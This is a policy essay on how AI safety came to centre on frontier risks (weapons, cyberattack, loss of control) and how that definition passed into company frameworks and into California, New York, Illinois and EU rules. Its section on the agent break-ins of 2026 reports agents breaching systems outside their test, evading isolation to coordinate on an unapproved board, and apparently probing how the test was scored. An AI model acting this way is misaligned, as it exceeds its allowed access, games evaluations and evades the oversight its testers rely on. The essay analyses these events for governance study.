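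In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), the Kenyan policy researcher Liz Orembo separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses it on a particular population. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and welfare software that allows no appeal. She also cites a United Nations scientific panel, which reported that machine translation had turned the word "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A model could pass every frontier test and still make that mistake, because testers seldom work in the languages concerned.

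Orembo adds that the usual safety measures depend on other institutions. Suppose a developer publishes a report admitting that its model translates medical terms badly in some African languages. A health regulator with staff and legal powers can stop hospitals from using the model, journalists can embarrass a hospital that keeps using it, and an injured patient can sue. In a country without those institutions, the report may change nothing. She accepts that the frontier dangers are legitimate concerns, and her argument doesn't require that anyone diverted attention from Africa, since officials could have left these harms out from the beginning.

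Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object to the ranking of harms itself. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the prevailing idea of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

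### Why defenders wanted a narrow scope

Tegmark's remark is a blunt version of an argument about scale. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. The title of a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the risk-management principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives has the same expected toll as the certain loss of a thousand. Extinction is also irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake.

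The expected toll of a disaster depends on its probability. If the chance is one in a billion, a disaster that would kill a million people has an expected toll of a thousandth of a life. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies disagreement about probability as one source of the dispute. People who work on aligning AI with human goals generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents beyond human control, while people in AI ethics tend to consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values, so agreeing on the probabilities would not end the dispute. The first tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the second gives priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. But even people who doubt that AI will escape human control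 can accept part of the early definition, because someone could use a chatbot to help make a weapon without the chatbot being superintelligent.

Defenders also claimed that governments had neglected these dangers. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible for the summit, said that in global discussions "there hasn't been in-depth work… solely on the Frontier". Marsh disagreed because he could name many well-funded organisations that worked on little else. Both may have been right, since Donelan was talking about international discussions and Marsh about research and campaigning.

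Another reason for the narrow scope is that few people could do anything about these dangers. Only the developer has a model before its release, whereas many bodies can act on biased hiring software, including employers, equality regulators and courts, at least in countries where they function. A term for the few models and companies concerned is therefore useful. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends "frontier AI" for that purpose, but warns that governance should not stop at the most advanced models.

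The most important diplomatic defence of a short list of risks is that it made agreement possible. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and they might not have come together at a summit on labour rights or state surveillance. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) compare Bletchley to climate summits, which prioritise global warming over local air pollution. That comparison supports a narrow summit only if the other problems have similarly influential forums.

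There is little evidence that a broader scope would have prevented agreement. The Declaration mentioned human rights, bias and privacy, and China signed it. Deepak P. recounts that a month later, 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI, which does not include China, adopted a declaration in New Delhi covering democratic values, dignity, personal data and intellectual property. He found hardly any plan in it for achieving those aims. Countries can evidently agree on a long list of principles, but they may find it harder to agree on a long list of actions, and the case for a narrow scope is stronger there.

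### What would count as distraction?

Frontier risk drew attention away from other harms only if those harms would otherwise have received more. Suppose a ministry has ten AI officials, two of whom work on discrimination, and it hires ten more to work on frontier risk. Discrimination's share of the staff falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but the same two people still work on it. Whether the new posts drew effort away depends on whether the ministry would otherwise have hired more people to work on discrimination, which the staff list doesn't show.

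The claim also covers several groups of people, who may have behaved differently:

- Members of the public may have worried less about present harms.
- Researchers may have studied them less.
- Officials may have spent less time and money on them.

### Public concern

The best evidence concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards. Participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Some read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

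Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines increased their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about harms such as bias. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments to declare the distraction claim simply untrue. The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, because reading some headlines in a survey differs from following the news for two years, and a person who expresses concern about bias hasn't necessarily done anything about it. Nor do the results establish that the worries are complements. That would require the catastrophic headlines to have increased concern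 about present harms, but the experiments found only that they didn't reduce it. The participants also weren't deciding what a summit would discuss. A review of research on human-like AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention to be open questions.

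Talk of extinction may not even mobilise people very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and reported that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They are campaigners looking for effective messages, so others should replicate the result before relying on it. Still, it is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, and neither result suggests that fear of extinction displaced the public's ordinary worries.

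### Research effort

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is a useful starting point because it reviews research from before the early definition could have changed the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh completed their database search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. They searched for work on AI that used words related to "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and then narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383.

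Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, the faulty or unusual data that cause errors. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. Fewer papers covered unsafe exploration during learning or attacks with deceptive inputs. The smallest group concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an agent would accept correction or alter its own code. Peer-reviewed safety research was therefore mostly about the reliability of existing systems, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating the whole field as a project about extinction.

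The review's sample has gaps that affect this picture. The review left out most preprints and all the online forums where much discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. It also excluded papers tied to a single application, which would remove many studies of harm in a hospital or a police force. The review is a good guide to what academic engineers meant by safety in 2023, but it cannot show what happened after that.

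Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of each year's total. The sharpest rise came just after the early definition, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers, on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025, but their share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent.

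Safety and ethics together grew from about 5 to about 12 per cent of all papers, so any work displaced by the new safety papers must have been mostly in subjects other than ethics. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable, but the counts can't be used to test that. The timing also doesn't show whether the definition caused the growth in safety work. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many researchers would have begun studying the safety of such systems even if no government had mentioned frontier AI.

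The fields differ more clearly in the evidence they use:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race. The number is low partly because Silva and Oduro told the language models to classify most work on social bias as ethics, to apply the narrow meaning of safety that companies use. They acknowledge this, and also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their category. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

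They also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The dangers at the centre of the early definition therefore received very little attention at these conferences. Most safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Companies and government institutes publish much of their work on weapons and control elsewhere, so the full amount is larger. Still, the small number is awkward for both sides, and anyone who says that catastrophic risk took over academic research has to explain it.

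In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five developers and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, such as aligning and testing models, and gave less attention to bias. The researchers also searched all 9,439 papers for subjects where deployed systems can do serious damage, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers on these subjects made up 4 per cent of the companies' output. After adjusting for shared authorship, the researchers counted eight papers on misinformation from the companies and 53 from the universities.

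But the universities' share was only 6 per cent. Professors with no product to sell neglected these subjects almost as much, so corporate priorities cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely reason, which Strauss and colleagues stress, is that outsiders can seldom see companies' records of how people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities on both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk. Their counts can't separate the two, since a company that wants to sell a reliable product has reason to test it before release whatever its managers believe about extinction.

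Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. From 102,329 conference papers they selected 6,442 on safety or ethics. Using keywords and a language model, they classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, about 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category, well above the share when the labels were shuffled at random. The links between the fields depended on very few people, since removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the figure to almost 91 per cent.

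Roytburg and Miller's near-even split seems to conflict with the rapid rise of safety that Silva and Oduro found. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since Roytburg and Miller counted work on robustness and explanation as safety. Their study also treats 2020 to 2025 as a single period, so it does not show whether the early definition widened the gap. It does suggest how a narrow group of advisers could stay narrow, because an official who began with a few safety researchers and asked them to recommend colleagues would meet few people from ethics.

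Roytburg and Miller also report complaints from engineers that calls for justice or inclusion seldom specify what to change in a model. If officials felt the same, they may have preferred safety researchers because those researchers offered a test that someone could run the following month.

### Policy effort

The critics are mainly concerned with what governments do, which is where there is the least evidence. A proper test would count the officials, budgets, consultations and laws devoted to each kind of harm before and after 2023, preferably in several countries. No one seems to have published such a count.

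The critics instead rely mostly on readings of texts. Deepak P. compares the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, where "safety" usually meant the safety of people, with a European Parliament press release of December 2023, which promised that AI itself would be safe. He infers that enthusiasm for AI safety had already begun to make structural harm a lower priority. But he is comparing a draft law with a press release, and the same sentence of the release also promised respect for fundamental rights. Oldenburg and Papyshev likewise argue that stories about existential risk shift governments' focus towards speculative dangers, but the three manifestos they analyse can show only how such a shift might happen, not that it did.

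Swoboda and colleagues offer counterexamples. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These cases rule out the extreme version of the claim, that governments stop addressing other harms altogether, but the response to those harms may still have been slower or weaker than it would otherwise have been.

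Before Bletchley, the British government left bias, misinformation and automation to other bodies. A better test is whether those bodies then received more money and staff. If they did, the division of work was sensible. If they got less while the frontier taskforce grew, the critics would have a strong case.

### Risk talk or commercial incentives?

Even if present harms did lose attention, talk of catastrophe may not have been the reason. Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential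 risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since a successful product would attract investors and alarm researchers at the same time. AI executives are also prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their industries too, usually by playing risks down. On this account, AI executives are prominent because they have money and power, and would be even without any talk of extinction.

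Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also think that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. They rely on the examples of Biden and Newsom for their argument about legislation. Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't always fixed, and point to steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

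This usefully corrects critics who attribute everything that companies gained after 2022 to risk talk, but it is less convincing as a defence of the early definition. Swoboda and colleagues show that other causes are plausible, mostly with single examples, but do not measure how much each contributed. The causes do not exclude each other, since wealth could get a company into the discussions while the definition of risk set the topics. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since someone worried about bias might clean up a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute, though that does not affect the logic.

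### The agent break-ins of 2026

Events have since supported one of the early warnings. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was probably to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

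Anderljung and colleagues had named both cyberattack and evasion of human control in July 2023, and the White House had asked companies to test how models use tools. Critics who dismissed all such concerns as science fiction were wrong in this case. But the incidents only partly support the early definition. The testers had given the agents hacking tasks, so the break-ins are better evidence of poor containment, and of agents exceeding their instructions, than of machines determined to escape human control. The incidents were not catastrophes, and they provide no evidence about biological weapons.

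They also do not settle whether other harms were neglected. A health ministry can be right to prepare for a pandemic and still spend too little on maternity care. Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question* (2026) makes this point about the companies that paused work on models over cybersecurity concerns. It argues that knowing when to slow down is important, but that most Americans encounter AI as a new tool at work, a data centre on the local grid, or a system that helps decide whether they get a job or a loan. A pause does not change any of this. A warning that proves correct may even draw more effort away from other problems than a false one, because officials have good reason to act on it.

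How much attention the definition draws away from other harms will depend partly on the remedy. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved outside researchers access to logs and incident records from deployed systems. They expect these records to help researchers study bias and detect early signs of catastrophic misuse. A government that required this access could use the same staff to investigate both kinds of harm, which it could not do if it funded only pre-release tests for weapons risks.

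## How did the definition pass into later rules?

By the autumn of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws that define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The definitions cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without supervision, and a model's escape from human control. Researchers, companies and governments had drawn up much the same list in 2023, and developers wrote it into their safety policies before legislators adopted it. Some of the 2023 documents also included bias and disinformation, but the later policies and laws mostly left them out.

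A matching list of risks does not prove copying, since almost anyone asked how a technology might kill thousands of people would mention biological weapons. For the most recent laws, the evidence also includes open admissions of copying and long passages of identical wording, but it is weaker for the earlier steps.

### Companies write their own policies

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. The first ones appeared in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, a number of companies promised to publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve that had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Six other signatories,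 among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework.

Frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Such promises have had some effect. In 2025 several developers said that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a danger threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

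The weapons promise closely resembles one of the four dangers in Anderljung and colleagues' July 2023 paper: a model that enables a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote that paper, so those companies already had people who knew its ideas. Cohere's research arm also contributed an author, but Cohere's framework departs furthest from the early definition.

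Bengio and colleagues summarise the risks that each of the twelve frameworks covers. Sorted by type, the totals are:

| Type of risk | Frameworks that name it | Exceptions or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or some of these | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All but Naver and Cohere, though Cohere lists malware |
| Loss of control, advanced autonomy or AI that automates AI research | 9 | All but Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA |
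| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 | Google DeepMind, G42 and NVIDIA |
| Discrimination | 2 | Cohere and NVIDIA |

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere includes harm from ordinary use, such as outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks also give less coverage to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without consent.

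Few companies explain why they include some risks and leave out others. Cohere says it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because it considered research on their likelihood immature and often unclear about how the harm would come about. OpenAI and Meta publish tests for including a risk, which should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues gave them credit for this but found that neither company explains why the excluded risks fail the tests. Discrimination may fail because employers and landlords discriminated long before AI, so the harm is not new, and because it usually builds up through many small decisions, some of which a court can reverse. Such tests favour sudden disasters over gradual harms, regardless of which does more harm in total.

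Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that assesses how developers manage risk, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. They are based on what companies have written down, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

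Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already identified. If the 2023 list missed something, the frameworks contain hardly any procedure for adding it. The evaluation may also reinforce the list, because it omits discrimination from the four areas it suggests companies cover: weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

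### A scientific report narrows its scope

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as weapons and loss of control. The second edition dropped the first four subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. It explains the new focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, so the early definition's influence is explicit here.

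Bengio and colleagues also give the practical reason that a United Nations scientific panel now covers the wider concerns, and that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. Besides catastrophes, the second edition covers scams and fake sexual images, and it has sections on jobs and human autonomy. But it contains much less about bias than the first edition.

### California puts the list into law

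California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk combines a measure of scale with a description of conduct, and a harm must satisfy both. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act, gives the wording. On scale, a frontier model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

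- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Under the Act, a billion-dollar loss is not a catastrophic risk unless it involves one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the 50 casualties and the three kinds of conduct together, as though any one of them were enough.

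The Act covers weapons, cyberattack and evasion of control, which all appeared in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but not disinformation, the paper's fourth example. Legislators also added several crimes against people and property that the 2023 documents had not singled out.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), prepared for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, provides some direct evidence of where the list came from. It cites the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement on loss of control and quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on persuasive AI. It also describes the drug-discovery experiment, although the single-purpose system used there would not be a frontier model under the bill. An earlier version of the bill had separately defined "dangerous capabilities", the central phrase of the July 2023 paper, before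 legislators merged it into the definition of catastrophic risk. This shows that the committee's staff knew the early definition and some of the evidence for it, but it does not establish that anyone drafted the three items directly from the 2023 texts.

The legislature's staff also knew about other harms, so ignorance of them cannot explain the Act's focus. Drawing on the first *International AI Safety Report*, the staff listed bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and lost jobs among risks that had already had effects in the real world. They described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as less established and still debated. The Act therefore regulates mainly the dangers that the staff considered more speculative. That is defensible, since a law on rare disasters has to be passed before one happens, and California had passed other laws on deepfakes.

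The companies' influence on the law is much clearer. The law's main provision requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a type of document that companies invented. In the Act's findings, the legislature says that major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice", and that the state now needs to make reporting compulsory because not all developers report enough.

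The Act let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. According to the committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. xAI's final framework, for example, left out specific danger thresholds that had been in the draft, although that happened in August 2025, before the Act passed. Anthropic has since published a separate compliance framework alongside its older voluntary policy, and Stelling and colleagues chose to assess the older one because they found it more comprehensive.

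SB 53 was a scaled-back successor to SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to follow. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported it. Several business associations opposed it, either outright or unless it was amended. To meet their concerns, the Committee reports, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded risks from information already available to the public elsewhere. Most of these changes reduced what developers had to do, but the bill still covered the same three core dangers.

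### New York and Illinois copy California

New York openly followed California in revising its own frontier law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and said she had agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that those amendments aligned the Act with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of the original provisions.

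Lawmakers in other states also borrowed California's rhetoric. California's legislature had declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The same words appear in the findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in an Illinois General Assembly bill separate from the one that became law there. The amendments to the RAISE Act also lowered New York's penalties, cutting the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

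Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). The version that passed the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same exemptions for public information and lawful federal activity. It also repeats the reference to "theft by false pretense", a phrase very unlikely to have been chosen independently.

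Illinois legislators kept the same list of dangers but changed what developers have to do. They restored the independent audit that California had dropped, and required it every year from 2028. They also gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template that now works as a national standard, because the largest developers operate in all three states.

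One explanation is path dependence. Pierson's argument requires an investment that makes change costly, and a plausible example is a developer's single compliance programme, with one set of tests and one team of lawyers, built around a shared definition. If a fourth state added discrimination to the definition, the company would need new tests and staff. But the laws are too recent to show that this cost has stopped anyone from changing the definition. Drafters may simply have copied a text that a governor had already signed, which is quick and politically safe.

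The laws differ in how easily they could change. Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and may recommend any update to the Act, so it could propose covering a wider set of dangers.

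### The compute threshold

The three states regulate frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anderljung and colleagues cited that number in July 2023 as a possible first test for models that might be dangerous, and President Biden's executive order used it a few months later. His successor rescinded the order, but the number had already spread. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to MultiState, the original RAISE Act used the same two figures.

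The evidence of copying is weaker for the executive order than for the later bills. In 2023, 10<sup>26</sup> was a round number just beyond the largest training runs, so officials who wanted to cover the next generation of models could have chosen it independently. New York's drafters are less likely to have chosen both the same operations count and the same cost as California's vetoed bill by chance. There is no doubt about copying in the final laws, because all three refer to "integer or floating-point operations", and the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York's thresholds match California's.

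The threshold is the total number of operations used in the whole training process. The California committee's analysis of SB 1047 mistakenly describes it as a rate, in operations per second. Officials like a total because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and California's Act says that any future definition should preferably allow early and simple decisions about who is covered.

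The drawback is that the count measures how much computing went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites Anderljung and colleagues as a source for focusing on the frontier but rejects the model as the thing to regulate. A fixed threshold soon covers old and ordinary models. The California committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing power as was used in 2023. At that rate, a developer whose best model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023 would be training one with 10<sup>27</sup> three years later, going from a tenth of the American threshold to ten times the threshold.

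A fixed threshold can also miss models it should cover. Ball points to reasoning models, which developers improve through extensive further training after the initial run. He says many thresholds written before this technique became common would have missed such models, though they were plainly at the frontier. He proposes regulating the company instead, including everything it builds and how it manages risk. SB 53 partly addresses his concerns by counting later training toward the compute total and reserving the heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold. It would still not cover a rich company whose very capable model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

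### Europe requires frameworks too

The European Union set its threshold for the most advanced general-purpose models at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the AI Act, developers have extra duties for models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. In 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice to help developers comply. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code, and signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Companies first wrote such frameworks voluntarily, but they are now part of the rules in both the EU and the United States.

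The European version requires more in some respects. A developer's framework has to meet the Code's criteria, whereas California lets the developer decide most of the content. The Code also covers documentation and copyright, which the state laws do not. For the most advanced models, it adds evaluation, risk reduction, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, which California's Act also covers in some form. These shared requirements are weak evidence of copying, because almost any regime for hazardous technology would include them. The use of company frameworks is stronger evidence, because regulators could have written detailed requirements themselves, as they do for aircraft.

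Not every government has started with the most powerful models. South Korea's AI law sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors, so a system's use matters more than its size. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to tell how any of these laws will affect what developers do.

### A hundred thousand refused claims

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In late 2026, a government agency uses it to assess benefit claims and wrongly refuses 100,000 people. Which of these rules apply?

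The three state laws do not cover the model. Only California's is already in force, and training the model took half the operations needed for it to count as a frontier model there. The developer therefore doesn't have to produce even the short transparency report that California requires for every new frontier model. That report would have stated the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If it had warned against using the model for benefits decisions, it might have helped a claimant's lawyer.

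If the developer then spends another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, a form of further training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the model becomes a frontier model under the Californian definition. The refusals still do not count as a catastrophic risk. If each of the 100,000 claimants lost $12,000, the total of $1.2 billion would exceed the limit for property damage, provided that a court accepted unpaid benefits as lost property and the separate decisions as one incident. But the model did not help anyone make a weapon, and it did not evade anyone's control, because the agency had asked it to assess claims. Staff approval of the decisions would count as human oversight. Even without that approval, a mistaken assessment is not a cyberattack, and it would be hard to call it theft. If 60 people died after losing medical cover, the harm would be large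 enough to qualify, but the model's conduct would still fall outside the definition.

In Europe, the original model exceeds the threshold by a factor of five, so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These requirements concern how the developer manages the model, and crossing the threshold does not by itself make wrongly refused benefits a systemic risk. The European rules for high-risk uses, which are based on a system's purpose, fit the case best, but the EU has postponed them.

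| Rules | Is the model covered? | Do they address the refusals? | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, below 10<sup>26</sup> | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, below 10<sup>26</sup> | No | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, below 10<sup>26</sup> | No | No, from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU duties for the most advanced models | Yes, above 10<sup>25</sup> | Only if they count as a systemic risk | Yes |
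| EU rules for high-risk uses | Depends on the use, not the operations | Most directly | No, postponed |

The company frameworks cover this case little better. Among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only NVIDIA's and Cohere's name discrimination. Either might apply if its company had built the model and the model had refused people because of their race or sex. Random errors would not be discrimination, although Cohere's wider category of harm in ordinary use might still cover them.

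The claimants may still be able to appeal under benefits law or sue under civil rights law, and neither route depends on how the developer trained the model. Defenders of the early definition can reasonably argue that frontier laws should deal with disasters no court could put right and leave the rest to older laws. This division works only if the older laws can cope with a system that makes 100,000 mistakes before anyone notices, and if claimants can find out why it rejected their claims.

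Britain relies on that division more than most countries. It hosted the summit that gave the early definition its widest endorsement, but Ritchie and colleagues found that by 2025 it still had no law on developing frontier models. Existing regulators oversee AI where people use it, so a British benefits claimant would turn to the agency and the relevant regulator, whatever the model's size. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making "significant or sensitive decisions" about them. Such a notice would help someone whose benefits have stopped more immediately than a developer's report on biological weapons would.

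## How far did developers steer the agenda?

AI developers invented the frontier safety framework, and California and the European Union have since written it into their rules. This clearly shows that developers influenced regulation, but it doesn't yet show regulatory capture, because a rule that suits a company may also suit everybody else.

### What would prove capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call something capture only if companies influenced policymakers and the resulting policy goes against the public interest. It isn't capture if a legislature writes a bad law without any help from industry, or if a developer persuades a ministry to adopt a good test for weapons risks.

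Some scholars define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That definition would cover almost every law that anyone has successfully lobbied on, including beneficial ones.

Legislators dropped independent audits from California's SB 53 to meet business associations' concerns, so the first half of the test, influence, is documented. The second half, whether the public lost anything, is much harder to establish because it depends on what the audits would have found. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If auditors there find serious faults that developers left out of their Californian reports, the case for capture will be much stronger.

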